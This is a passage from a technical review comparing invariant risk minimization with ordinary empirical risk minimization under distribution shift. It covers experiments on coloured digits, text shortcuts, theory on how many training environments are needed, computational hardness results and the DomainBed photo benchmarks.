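| Version | Method | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples | 60,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | ERM | 47.3 | 15.8 | 8.2 |
| Covariate shift | IRM | 42.8 | 14.8 | 9.6 |
| Anti-causal | ERM | 78.0 | 74.7 | 72.0 |
| Anti-causal | IRM | 77.1 | 60.4 | 32.8 |
| Confounded | ERM | 65.2 | 66.9 | 67.6 |
| Confounded | IRM | 65.6 | 59.3 | 44.9 |
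| Hybrid | ERM | 65.4 | 62.1 | 59.7 |
| Hybrid | IRM | 67.0 | 51.5 | 32.8 |

Under covariate shift, ERM and IRM both rely on colour at first but largely stop as the data grow, so the remedy is more data and the choice of method matters little. In the other three versions, ERM's error hardly improves between 1,000 and 60,000 examples, while IRM's falls substantially.

But IRM's advantage appears only with enough data. With 1,000 examples, it is no better than ERM in any of these three versions, and with 5,000 it is still no better in the anti-causal and confounded versions. In the confounded version, its error is still 45% with the full dataset, not much better than random guessing.

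Ahuja and colleagues also ran regressions with ten features and measured the squared distance between the fitted coefficients and the invariant ones. With a common cause and 50 examples, the distance was 1.48 for ERM and 0.59 for IRM. With 2,000 examples, it was 0.07 for both. ERM is biased in this problem, but the bias is so small that correcting it gains nothing, so knowing that a common cause exists is not enough to justify IRM. Under covariate shift with 2,000 examples, ERM's distance was about half of IRM's.

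### Choosing the penalty weight

IRM users must choose λ before seeing the test environment. The usual method is to hold out part of the training data and keep the value that gives the best accuracy on it. On Coloured MNIST this favours a model that relies on colour, because colour predicts the label better than shape does in both training environments. Holding out an entire training environment has the same problem, since colour agrees with the label at least 80% of the time in each, while shape agrees with it only 75% of the time.

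Ahuja and colleagues did choose λ with held-out data from the training environments, but they considered only values from 10,000 to 100,000. These are all strong penalties, so the search could not return anything close to ERM, and they had in effect decided to require invariance before they looked at the validation data. Like Arjovsky and colleagues, they applied the large penalty only after 190 of IRM's 1,000 training steps, and when to apply it is another setting that an analyst has to choose.

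Choosing λ by accuracy in the test environment instead would favour shape, but it uses information that the method is supposed to do without. With even a few hundred labelled test images, an analyst could see that the correlation with colour had reversed. The choice of λ therefore depends on a judgement about which shifts to expect, and that judgement cannot be based on accuracy in the training environments. The same difficulty affects broad comparisons on photographs, where carefully tuned ERM is hard to outperform.

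### Shortcuts in text

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, made a similar comparison with text. They used three datasets: Amazon book reviews that readers found helpful or unhelpful, AG News articles on four topics, and IMDB descriptions of thrillers and romances. DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, turned each text into 768 numbers. They kept this model fixed and trained only a linear classifier on top, so ERM and IRM fitted the same parameters.

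For each dataset they created three kinds of shortcut, meaning an unstable feature that makes the training task easier.

- **Label-generated.** They inserted a word linked to the label, such as "moon" or "sun", before common words like "the" and "of". The word agreed with the label 70% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and never in the test data. They also flipped 20% of the training labels.
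- **Confounding.** A hidden variable influenced both the label and the inserted word. The word matched this variable 99% and 90% of the time in training and never in the test data.
- **Selection bias.** They inserted nothing but chose examples so that an existing feature, such as a review's star rating or the length of a text, fitted the label in 70% or 90% of the training examples and in none of the test examples.

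The label-generated shortcut closely resembles the coloured digits. With 20% label noise, even a classifier that read the text perfectly would match only 80% of the training labels, and the inserted word also matches 80% of them in the pooled data. No classifier reads the text perfectly, so the word predicts the training labels better than a classifier's reading of the text does.

The next table gives accuracies on new data like the training data and on the test data with the shortcut reversed. The last column uses the earlier break-even calculation to give the share of reversed cases above which IRM has the higher average accuracy.

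| Shortcut and dataset | Like training: ERM / IRM | Reversed: ERM / IRM | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated, Amazon | 81.4 / 75.8 | 11.7 / 67.2 | 9% |
| Label-generated, AG News | 81.0 / 76.9 | 41.7 / 79.8 | 10% |
| Label-generated, IMDB | 81.2 / 79.0 | 14.7 / 72.8 | 4% |
| Confounding, Amazon | 86.9 / 83.3 | 50.1 / 63.8 | 21% |
| Confounding, AG News | 86.2 / 74.5 | 24.4 / 69.9 | 20% |
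| Confounding, IMDB | 74.0 / 71.8 | 62.2 / 69.1 | 24% |
| Selection bias, Amazon | 84.3 / 78.8 | 54.4 / 72.1 | 24% |
| Selection bias, AG News | 92.6 / 88.1 | 75.6 / 83.6 | 36% |
| Selection bias, IMDB | 79.4 / 71.6 | 20.9 / 70.1 | 14% |

ERM is more accurate in all nine cases when nothing shifts, and IRM is more accurate in all nine when the shortcut reverses. But a complete reversal is an extreme test. For the selection shortcut in AG News, more than a third of future articles would have to break the usual pattern before IRM became more accurate than ERM.

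Grunenwald and colleagues chose λ = 100 because it usually gave the best or nearly the best accuracy on the reversed data, so they tuned IRM with information that a real user would not have. In the same search, ERM beats IRM under confounding at every λ they tried, on all three datasets and at every level of label noise. This conflicts with their main results and makes the confounding rows in the table less reliable than the others.

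The search also supports the argument that ERM is enough when the stable feature predicts the label well, and fails when label noise makes the shortcut more predictive than the stable feature. With the label-generated shortcut in AG News and no flipped labels, ERM scored 80.7% on the reversed data and IRM with λ = 100 scored 73.3%. With 25% of the labels flipped, ERM fell to 30.9% while IRM scored 80.5%.

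IRM's performance also depends on how much the shortcut's strength differs between the training environments. When Grunenwald and colleagues made the shortcut equally strong in both, IRM did no better than ERM. A small difference was often enough for IRM to start improving, and larger differences generally helped more. The IMDB results also depend on keeping the two genres equally common in every environment. Genre affects the description's wording, so if one genre became more common, the best prediction from the same words would change, as it did for the cough in the screening programme.

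Two further experiments used more realistic shortcuts. One trained models to distinguish pairs of professions, such as physician and nurse, using Bias in Bios, a collection of about 400,000 short biographies. Grunenwald and colleagues sampled the training data so that 99% of people in one environment and 80% in the other had the gender more common in their profession. Nobody in the test data did. They also flipped 25% of the training labels. Across ten pairs, the average accuracy was 43% for ERM and 79% for IRM. On average, the gain was largest for similar professions, where the rest of the text gives fewer clues. For attorneys and paralegals, however, IRM reached only 47%, which is worse than guessing.

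The other experiment put actors' names into 5% of film reviews. Morgan Freeman's name appeared mostly in positive training reviews and Adam Sandler's mostly in negative ones. The test used three versions of each review, one with no added name, one with a name that matched its sentiment and one with a name that did not.

| Test reviews | ERM | IRM, λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No added name | 75.9% | 71.6% |
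| Name fits the sentiment | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| Name contradicts the sentiment | 57.4% | 67.1% |
| All three together | 73.9% | 70.4% |

IRM depends much less on the names but is less accurate overall. With λ = 10 its overall accuracy was 74.5%, slightly above ERM's, but the names still had most of their effect. At λ = 100 the penalty also overcorrected, so adding Adam Sandler's name to a positive review made the classifier more likely to label it correctly.

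In all of these experiments, the researchers knew the shortcut and created environments that differed in its strength. Natural groupings may not differ in this way. Grunenwald and colleagues cite a study by Dranker and co-workers in which IRM helped little when the environments were ordinary genres of text, and more when they differed in a known bias. Someone who knows the bias might remove it, as the greyscale model removes colour. Gender is harder to remove from a biography because names, pronouns and many other words can reveal it, so there is more reason to use IRM on biographies than on the digits.

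## A linear model with many unstable features

The coloured digits have one unstable feature, which two training environments are enough to expose, but medical records and photographs may have hundreds. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses how many environments IRM needs in such cases, using a model simple enough to solve exactly.

The label y is 1 or −1, and it shifts the mean of every feature:

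stable features = y·μ_c + noise with variance σ_c²
unstable features = y·μ_e + noise with variance σ_e²

The noise is normal and independent. μ_c and σ_c are the same in every environment e, while μ_e and σ_e depend on e. The learner observes a mixture of all these features, from which it could in principle recover each one. Rosenfeld and colleagues assume unlimited data, so any failure comes from the IRM objective and not from a small sample.

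If a feature has mean m·y and noise variance v, the best classifier gives it the weight 2m/v. A representation consisting of that one feature therefore satisfies the IRM constraint if m/v is the same in every training environment.

### Two environments and two unstable features

This example has one stable feature, C, and two unstable features, A and B. Every noise variance is 1, and the two labels are equally common. The table gives the feature means when y = 1, and their signs reverse when y = −1.

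| Environment | C | A | B | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Training 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| New | 1 | −2 | 0 | −2 |

The best weight for A is 4 in the first environment and 0 in the second, so A alone breaks the constraint. B alone breaks it too. But A + B has mean 2 and variance 2 in both training environments, so its best weight is 2 in both. A representation that outputs C and A + B therefore satisfies the constraint, even though A and B are both unstable.

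| Predictor | Accuracy in both training environments | Accuracy in the new environment |
|---|---|---|
| C alone | 84% | 84% |
| A + B alone | 92% | 8% |
| C and A + B | 96% | 28% |

IRM chooses the permitted predictor with the lowest training risk, which is in the last row. ERM chooses the same predictor, because the log-odds of the label in the pooled data are exactly 2C + 2(A + B), so IRM has no advantage over ERM here. The constraint can fail even without these symmetric numbers. If B had mean 1 instead of 2 in the second environment, A + 2B would satisfy the constraint.

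### Counting environments

A weighted sum of unstable features, with weights p, satisfies the constraint if

p·μ_e = t·σ_e² in every training environment e

for a single number t. Each environment adds one linear equation. The unknowns are t and one weight for each of the d unstable features, so E environments leave at least d + 1 − E degrees of freedom. Some freedom remains until E exceeds d.

For linear representations, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that if E is at most d and the environments' means are linearly independent, some representation that uses unstable features satisfies the constraint and has a lower risk than the best predictor that uses only stable features. They also prove that if E is greater than d, then under mild conditions every representation that satisfies the constraint and supports a useful classifier ignores the unstable features.

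In the example, a third environment where A and B both have mean 2 would force the weights a and b to be zero, because they would have to satisfy 2a = 2b = 2a + 2b. A third environment where both means are 1 would not help, because A + B would again have mean 2. The mild conditions exclude such cases, in which a new environment is an average of the old ones.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also ran a simulation with three stable and six unstable features. The stable features alone gave 71.9% accuracy, while the unstable ones allowed 99.8% as long as nothing shifted. With up to five training environments, IRM performed much like ERM, and both failed badly when the unstable correlations reversed. With seven or more, IRM came close to the best invariant predictor. With six it occasionally did, perhaps because the optimiser had trouble finding the one remaining bad solution. Even with seven or more,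 IRM often collapsed to the ERM solution unless the penalty weight and learning rate were carefully tuned.

### A predictor that is invariant only near the training data

The count applies to linear representations. For non-linear ones, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that passes as invariant in training and fails elsewhere:

1. In the space of unstable features, draw a ball around the centre of each cluster of training data, large enough to hold almost all of the cluster.
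2. Inside the balls, predict from the stable features only.
3. Outside them, predict from all the features, as ERM would.

With 100 unstable features, noise variance 1 and a suitable radius for the balls, at most about four training examples in a million fall outside them. The predictor's IRMv1 penalty is almost zero, and its training risk can be slightly lower than that of the truly invariant predictor because the ERM rule does better on those few examples. An analyst would need an enormous sample to tell the two predictors apart.

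Almost all data from a sufficiently distant environment fall outside the balls, where the predictor is the same as ERM's. If the unstable correlations also reverse strongly enough, the predictor is wrong about 97% of the time. Invariance on the training data therefore guarantees little about how a predictor behaves in regions the training data do not cover.

The theorem proves that such a predictor exists and scores well, but not that gradient descent would find it. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* also points out that the construction needs environments that barely overlap. The coloured digits overlap because the test images show the same shapes and colours as the training images in different proportions. A network therefore has no separate region in which it could switch to the ERM rule.

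### Where the practical penalty goes wrong

The failures so far would affect IRM even with an exact solution to its constrained problem. IRMv1 has a further weakness, which *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* demonstrates with two features that each take the value 1 or −1. The first disagrees with the label 10% of the time in every environment. The second disagrees 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% in the test environment. The losses below are half the mean squared error with unlimited data.

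| Predictor | Training, 20% | Training, 25% | Test, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 as its penalty weight λ grows without limit | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

Exact IRM uses only the first feature. IRMv1 relies on the second feature even more than ERM does, and a stronger penalty increases this reliance.

The penalty measures only whether multiplying every output by the same number would lower the risk. When both features are 1, the IRMv1 predictor outputs 0.96, while the true average label is 0.95 in the first training environment and 0.93 in the second. When the first feature is 1 and the second is −1, it outputs 0.29, while the true averages are 0.38 and 0.50. Its outputs are too high in the first case and too low in the second, and these errors balance so that no single multiplier lowers the risk.

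Adding environments of the same kind would not expose the problem, because the condition for a zero penalty is linear in the second feature's rate of disagreement. A predictor that meets the condition at two different rates therefore meets it at every rate. Exact IRM would reject this predictor even without the extra environments, because the average label for a given output differs between environments.

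All three predictors choose the label that the first feature indicates, so each is right 90% of the time even in the test environment. Their confidence suffers, however, which matters if someone uses the outputs as probabilities. When neural networks were trained on coloured digits with the same rates of disagreement, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss, so the practical penalty did not help there, though it was not clearly harmful.

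Finite samples cause a separate problem, because sampling error makes even a stable relationship differ slightly between environments. Suppose the first feature disagrees with the label 25% of the time in three environments, but the sampled rates are 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, with similar small errors in the second feature. With an unlimited penalty, IRMv1 discards the stable relationship and predicts zero for every case, so a very large λ is safe only with a very large sample.

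### When IRM minimises the worst-case risk

Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, give conditions under which exact IRM does achieve its aim. They consider every environment in which the label has the same distribution given the stable features, and they do not assume linearity or normal noise. With squared loss, the solution to the constrained problem minimises worst-case risk over all these environments if four conditions hold:

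- Every representation that is invariant in the training environments is invariant in all environments.
- The training data together cover all values of the stable features.
- The representation has more dimensions than there are stable features.
- The density of the outcome given the stable features is continuous.

For classification with cross-entropy loss, the last condition is instead that at least two labels must be possible at every value of the stable features. This excludes problems like the cows and camels example, where ERM needs only enough varied data.

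An analyst can meet the third condition by choosing a large enough representation, and the fourth is mild. The first is demanding and is the one that fails in the example with A and B, because A + B is invariant in the two training environments but not in the new one. Toyota and Fukumizu note that nobody has found general conditions on the training environments that guarantee the first condition in their setting. Their theorem also does not cover IRMv1, so it does not rule out the two-feature failure above.

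### Selecting variables instead of learning a representation

If the analyst can observe A, B and C separately, two environments can be enough. Fan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares*, choose weights b that minimise

Σₑ E[(Yᵉ − Xᵉb)²] + λ Σⱼ Σₑ (E[(Yᵉ − Xᵉb)Xⱼᵉ])²

where j runs only over features with non-zero weight. The first term is the usual squared error. The second is zero when the prediction error is uncorrelated with every selected feature in every environment, which means that the same weights are the best ones for those features everywhere.

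In the example, least squares on the pooled data predicts the label as (A + B + C)/4, with a total squared error of 0.5 over the two environments and a penalty of 0.25λ. The best prediction from C alone is C/2, with a total squared error of 1 and no penalty. At λ = 3, the error plus penalty is 1.25 for least squares and 1 for C/2, the lowest value for any linear predictor.

IRM fails on the same data because its representation can merge A and B into one feature before invariance is checked. Fan and colleagues' penalty checks A and B individually, so their method suits a table of meaningful variables better than an image.

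Fan and colleagues prove that their method finds the right weights if it has enough data, λ is large enough, and every set of features that includes a misleading one has different least-squares weights in at least two environments. The error then shrinks as fast as in ordinary linear regression. They also prove that these weights minimise worst-case risk over all distributions with the same conditional mean and bounded variances. Finding the right weights is impossible with only one environment, because for any set of weights that includes unstable features, some permitted distribution makes those weights the best ones.

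Two environments can still fail to reveal an unstable feature by coincidence. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) discusses a case where X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂ with strength ½ in one environment and 2 in the other. Y and the noise in X₂ both have variance 1. When the strength is s, the least-squares weight for predicting Y from X₂ is s/(s² + 1), which equals 0.4 in both environments. X₁ and X₂ also have the same total squared error, so the criterion cannot separate them. Invariant causal prediction would do better because it also compares the error variances, which are 0.8 and 0.2 for X₂. A third environment with strength 1 would also reveal the instability, because the weight there is 0.5. Such coincidences are rare when interventions vary freely.

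### How diversity affects the amount of data needed

In both examples, the result depends as much on how the environments differ as on how many there are. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) use a diversity parameter γ to measure how much the environments differ. In the simplest version of their model, γ is the largest difference in the mean of any one unstable feature between any two environments.

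A large γ is not sufficient. In the earlier example, A and B each differ a lot between the training environments, but A + B doesn't differ at all. Zhou and colleagues therefore also use a matrix built from the differences between the environments' means:

F = Σ (μ_e − μ_e′)(μ_e − μ_e′)ᵀ, summed over pairs of environments

The smallest eigenvalue of F measures how much the environments differ in the direction where they differ least. For the two training environments the eigenvalues are 8 and 0, and the zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction A + B. Adding a third environment where A and B both have mean 2 raises the smallest eigenvalue to 4, while adding one where both have mean 1 leaves it at zero. F can have no zero eigenvalue only if there are more environments than unstable dimensions, as in Rosenfeld and colleagues' theorem.

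When the smallest eigenvalue is at least of order γ², and under further regularity conditions, the number of examples needed in each environment is proportional to

n* = k(d − k) / (E·γ²)

Here d is the total number of features, k is the number of stable dimensions, and k(d − k) is the number of quantities needed to specify which directions are stable. The estimation error falls in proportion to 1/n well above this threshold, but no method works reliably well below it, however much computing power it has. Halving γ quadruples the threshold, while halving the number of environments doubles it, as long as the remaining environments still differ in every unstable direction.

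Simulations with 20 features, four of them stable, fit this pattern. When γ rose from 0.1 to 0.6, the share of stable features that the method selected rose from 20% to 100%. In a separate test, increasing the sample size from 200 to 2,000 raised this share from 70% to 100%. The simulations usually had only four environments, whereas the condition on F would require 17. The method could succeed with so few because it had to choose among individual features, not rule out every combination of them.

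### When the answer exists but is hard to compute

Even if the data are varied enough to determine which features are stable, there may be no practical way to find them. Checking every subset of features means testing about a million subsets for 20 features and about 10¹⁵ for 50.

Gu and colleagues study the problem of deciding whether any non-empty set of features has the same non-zero least-squares weights in two environments. They prove that it is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case quickly if P ≠ NP, the widely held conjecture that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find. The proof translates logic puzzles into pairs of covariance matrices, so that each solution of a puzzle corresponds to an invariant set. A fast algorithm for finding invariant sets would therefore also solve the puzzles quickly.

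The algorithm in this problem receives the exact covariances, so more data would not help. The problem stays hard even when the environments differ enough to identify the right answer. This limit is more severe than in sparse regression, where the lasso runs quickly and guarantees a reasonable prediction error even when it selects the wrong variables. Gu and colleagues show that no fast method can offer a similar guarantee for invariant prediction in general.

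Zhou and colleagues reach a related conclusion with weaker support. They assume that exhaustive search can solve a certain kind of problem, in which one hidden combination of a few features predicts the label, but that no fast algorithm can. They then add one unstable feature whose relation to the label varies between environments. Any fast method that found the stable direction in the new data would solve the original problem, which contradicts the assumption. Known results on finding hidden groups in random networks motivate the assumption, but Zhou and colleagues do not claim that it follows from them. The difficulty comes from the hidden combination, not from the unstable feature, so Gu and colleagues' proof is more informative about invariance itself.

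Both are worst-case results, and ordinary datasets may be easier. Zhou and colleagues list favourable cases, such as when the unstable features' correlations with the label visibly change, or when stable and unstable features are uncorrelated within each environment. Gu and colleagues propose a compromise that adds a penalty to pooled least squares. Each feature's penalty depends on how much predictions that include it vary between environments, assessed using feature subsets of limited size. With no penalty, the result is ERM. As the penalty grows, the weights move continuously towards the invariant solution if the subsets are large enough to identify it. An analyst who expects moderate shifts can choose an intermediate penalty.

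### What an analyst can check

Zhou and colleagues recommend a simple check, which is to compute each feature's correlation with the label in every environment and look at the range. In the example with A, B and C, C's correlation is 0.71 in both environments, while A's is 0.89 in one and 0 in the other. The check would also catch X₂ in Gu and colleagues' coincidence, because its correlation with Y is 0.45 in one environment and 0.89 in the other. But A + B has a correlation of 0.82 in both training environments, so checking features one at a time is not enough when a model can combine them. The smallest eigenvalue of F is then more informative, if the analyst can estimate it.

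Zhou and colleagues also computed the median range for features that networks had learned through ERM. On one version of the coloured digits, it was 0.12 when the environments were similar and 0.45 when they differed more. IRM's accuracy on the worst-affected group rose from 61% to 84%, and ERM's rose almost as much, from 54% to 76%. The range therefore indicates how hard the problem is more clearly than which method to use. When it is small, they advise looking for environments that differ more before collecting more examples from similar ones.

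The number of environments needed depends on how many independent ways they differ, which can be far fewer than the number of features. In Grunenwald and colleagues' experiments, IRM worked with 768 text features and two environments, probably because each shortcut varied in essentially one respect. Two hospitals may differ in their patients, equipment, coding habits and treatment policies at once. Data from those two alone could not rule out every combination of these differences that happens to predict equally well in both.

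## Photo benchmarks, where specialised methods do not beat ordinary training

Photographs from different sources can differ in lighting, background, camera angle and artistic style at once, and most photo benchmarks supply only three training environments. That is probably too few for IRM to rule out every unstable combination of features, by Rosenfeld and colleagues' count. In a large 2020 comparison on such data, IRM did slightly worse than ERM, and no specialised method did much better than ERM.

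Researchers disagree about why specialised methods do not beat ERM on photo benchmarks. ERM may already learn stable features from the photos, or the benchmarks may contain few shifts that would reduce the accuracy of a model that uses unstable features.

### DomainBed

Domain generalisation is the task of predicting in environments absent from training. By 2020 researchers had published dozens of methods for it, but they had tested them with different networks, datasets and tuning procedures. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a common test suite of seven datasets, and compared ERM with eight specialised methods on it under the same conditions.

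| Dataset | What the model predicts | Environments |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | one of two labels | three strengths of the colour correlation |
| Rotated MNIST | the digit | six angles of rotation |
| PACS | one of 7 kinds of object | photos, art paintings, cartoons, sketches |
| VLCS | one of 5 kinds of object | four photo collections |
| Office-Home | one of 65 kinds of object | art, clip art, product pictures, ordinary photos |
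| Terra Incognita | one of 10 wildlife classes | automatic cameras at four locations |
| DomainNet | the kind of object | six styles of picture |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out each environment in turn and trained on the others. They tuned every method equally, trying 20 random combinations of settings such as the learning rate and the penalty weight. They repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total.

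They also compared three rules for choosing among the 20 combinations:

- **Training validation.** Keep the model with the best accuracy on held-out data from the training environments.
- **Leave one environment out.** Train without one of the training environments, measure accuracy on it, and repeat for each. Then retrain on all of them with the settings that had the best average.
- **Oracle.** Keep the model with the best accuracy on labelled data from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not regard this as a valid benchmark, because a real user would not have the labels.

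The next table gives the average test accuracy over all seven datasets.

| Selection rule | ERM | IRM | Best of the nine methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training validation | 67.0% | 66.0% | 67.2% (CORAL) |
| Leave one environment out | 63.8% | 62.9% | 64.7% (MMD) |
| Oracle | 68.9% | 69.2% | 69.4% (MMD) |

CORAL and MMD train the network to produce features with similar distributions in every environment. Under all three rules, the best method beat ERM by less than one percentage point.

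Under each selection rule, a single dataset accounts for most of the difference between ERM and IRM. With training validation, IRM's deficit comes mainly from DomainNet, where it scored 35.7% and ERM scored 41.2%. Their averages on the other six datasets differ by about 0.2 points. Under the oracle rule, IRM's small lead comes from Coloured MNIST, where it scored 70.2% and ERM scored 58.5%. On the five datasets of ordinary pictures, ERM has the higher oracle average, at about 65% compared with 63% for IRM.

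ERM also beat the best published averages on four of the datasets, including PACS, where it scored 85.7% against a previous best of 84.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect this was due to a larger network (ResNet-50), careful tuning and data augmentation (randomly altering the training images). They describe augmentation as a way of removing features. For example, they turned 10% of the images grey, which makes colour a less reliable clue, much as the greyscale model did for the digits.

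They also point out that in the datasets other than Coloured MNIST, the environment changes what the images look like but probably not how the label depends on the image, since a sketch of a dog still shows a dog. This is covariate shift, under which ERM and IRM have the same target predictor. Zhou and colleagues add that specialised methods do best when the unstable signal is simple and shifts strongly, whereas the shifts in DomainBed are subtler and involve many features.

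### Comparisons since 2020

Reported gains are larger for newer methods. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) gives the following accuracies on PACS. The last column shows the lowest accuracy across the four test environments.

| Method | Average | Worst environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 83.8% | 76.0% (cartoons) |
| IRM | 81.1% | 71.1% (sketches) |
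| CORAL | 83.5% | 76.6% (cartoons) |
| DynMoE | 85.2% | 71.7% (sketches) |
| Fishr | 85.5% | 78.4% (cartoons) |
| SAGM | 86.4% | 80.7% (cartoons) |

SAGM's average is 2.6 points above ERM's here, but only 0.7 points above the 85.7% that ERM reached in DomainBed in 2020. Differences in procedure make such comparisons between studies unreliable, so *A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization* (2026) compares its method with a new run of DomainBed's ERM instead of with published scores.

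The comparison with ERM also depends on the score used. DynMoE beats ERM by 1.4 points on average but is 4.3 points worse in its worst environment. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that EQRM has a higher average than ERM on DomainBed, but warns that averages can mislead. EQRM is designed to perform well in most environments, including unusually hard ones, which cannot be tested on datasets with only four or six environments.

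Gains can also disappear when the whole network is trained. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) tested a new causal method on features from a smaller, frozen network, ResNet-18, and reported average gains of about two to four points on PACS, VLCS and Office-Home. When the whole network was trained, the method scored 95.0% on the photos in PACS, compared with 95.1% for ERM and 95.2% for IRM. This second test covered only photos, the easiest of the four environments in PACS.

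Photos are easy partly because image networks usually start from weights learned on photographs, so they have already been trained on similar images. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) criticises the standard definition of the task for not addressing pretrained weights. How to select a model also remains an open problem. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026) trained 540 models on three of the DomainBed datasets, using ERM, IRM and three other methods, to compare rules for choosing which of 51 saved versions of each model to keep.

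According to *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022), many specialised methods learn features that are invariant across the training environments but not in new ones. In other cases the features become more invariant everywhere but less informative about the new environment, which limits accuracy.

### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found that on many datasets, models with higher in-distribution accuracy also tended to have higher out-of-distribution accuracy. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest neighbours to large neural networks, and plotted each model's two accuracies against each other. If ERM relied heavily on harmful shortcuts, improving its accuracy on the training distribution should often make it worse elsewhere.

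A line was fitted to the accuracies after a probit transform, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, turning accuracies of 50%, 84% and 98% into roughly 0, 1 and 2. The R² values below give the share of variation in transformed out-of-distribution accuracy that the line explains.

| Training data | Test data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photos of objects | CIFAR-10.2, a new test set collected in a similar way | 0.997 |
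| ImageNet, a large photo collection | ImageNet-V2, a new test set collected in a similar way | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Later satellite images, worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | Cameras at new locations | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras at new locations | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10, changing a model's size, training time or number of training examples changed its accuracy on both the original and the shifted test data, but the linear relationship between the two accuracies stayed the same.

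On the coloured digits, the more a model relies on colour, the better it does in training and the worse it does in the test environment, so the line slopes down. On real data the lines slope up, which looks like good news for ERM, and many researchers concluded from this that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice.

Most models lose accuracy on the new data even when the line slopes upward. The slope shows only that models with higher accuracy on the original data usually have higher accuracy on the new data too. Miller and colleagues say it is unclear whether raising in-distribution accuracy is the best way to improve out-of-distribution accuracy.

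They also found exceptions, such as Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, where models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored between about 50% and 95% at a new hospital. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports that on some real data, models with higher in-distribution accuracy tend to have lower out-of-distribution accuracy. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy labels combined with many irrelevant features can be enough to cause this inverse relationship.

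### Can varied training data make ERM learn stable features?

Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, propose that ERM does well when its training environments differ enough from one another. They begin with a linear example:

y = γz₁ + ε₁
z₂ = y + ε₂

Here z₁ causes y, and y causes z₂. If the noise terms ε₁ and ε₂ have variances b and c, least squares gives z₁ the weight γc/(b + c) and z₂ the weight b/(b + c). The weight on z₂ is one half when c equals b and one tenth when c is nine times b, so ERM comes close to the invariant predictor in the second case.

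Zheng and Teng then let c grow from one environment to the next and credit the improvement to the differences between environments. But the formula depends on the size of c, and a single environment with c = 9b would give the same small weight. In their simulation, b is 1, and c runs from 1 to 3 in one dataset and from 1 to 30 in the other. The average of c therefore rises from 2 to 15.5, which by itself cuts the weight on z₂ in the pooled data from 0.33 to about 0.06.

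Their experiment with coloured digits has the same problem. When they changed how often colour agreed with the label in the two training environments from 90% and 80% to 90% and 50%, ERM's accuracy in the reversed test environment rose from 28.3% to 49.5%. This change makes the environments differ more, but it also lowers colour's average agreement from 85% to 70%, below shape's 75%. If colour agreed with the label 70% of the time in both environments, the environments would not differ at all, and the best classifier would still follow shape. IRM also still beat ERM on the more varied pair, with 57.4%.

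Varied environments can still help. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) found that adding a training environment with reversed colours brought worst-case accuracy on the digits much closer to the median. The extra data weaken the correlation between colour and label in the pooled data, so ERM benefits too.

Zheng and Teng's main theorem is about E environments with noise-free labels. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another, and α is an upper limit on this divergence between any two environments. For any predictor, the theorem claims that with probability at least 1 − δ,

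share of environments with an error of at least ε ≤ 1 − (α + ln 2)/ln(E − 1) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2E))

The error is the average distance between the predictor and the function that gives the correct labels. The theorem requires α to be positive and at most ln((E − 1)/2). With 101 environments and 95% confidence, the bound on the error falls from about 75% at α = 1 to 32% at α = 3, so a larger shift appears to guarantee better predictions. A second version allows noisy labels in yes-or-no problems, as long as no input is equally likely to have either label.

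The theorem cannot explain the results on PACS. With three training environments, the condition requires α to be at most ln 1 = 0, but α must be positive.

The proof also contains an error. Fano's lemma gives a minimum for the average probability of error, but the proof treats this minimum as a maximum, as if showing that an error rate is at least 20% also showed that it is at most 20%.

A simple case shows that the theorem is false as stated. Because α is only an upper limit, an analyst can set it to the highest permitted value even if all the environments are identical. With 1,001 environments, the right-hand side is then about 4%. Under the theorem, every predictor, even one that gets every label wrong, would have a large error in at most 4% of environments.

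Zheng and Teng separately claim that ERM finds an invariant predictor when the features include all the causes of the outcome and neither the environment nor any hidden variable alters their linear effect. The features must also exclude effects of the outcome, because least squares gives weight to one such effect, z₂, in their own example. Zheng and Teng acknowledge that few real datasets meet their assumption, and all their experiments use synthetic data. Their paper does not establish that ERM learns mostly stable features from photographs, though ERM may well do so.

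### Label noise as a condition for failure

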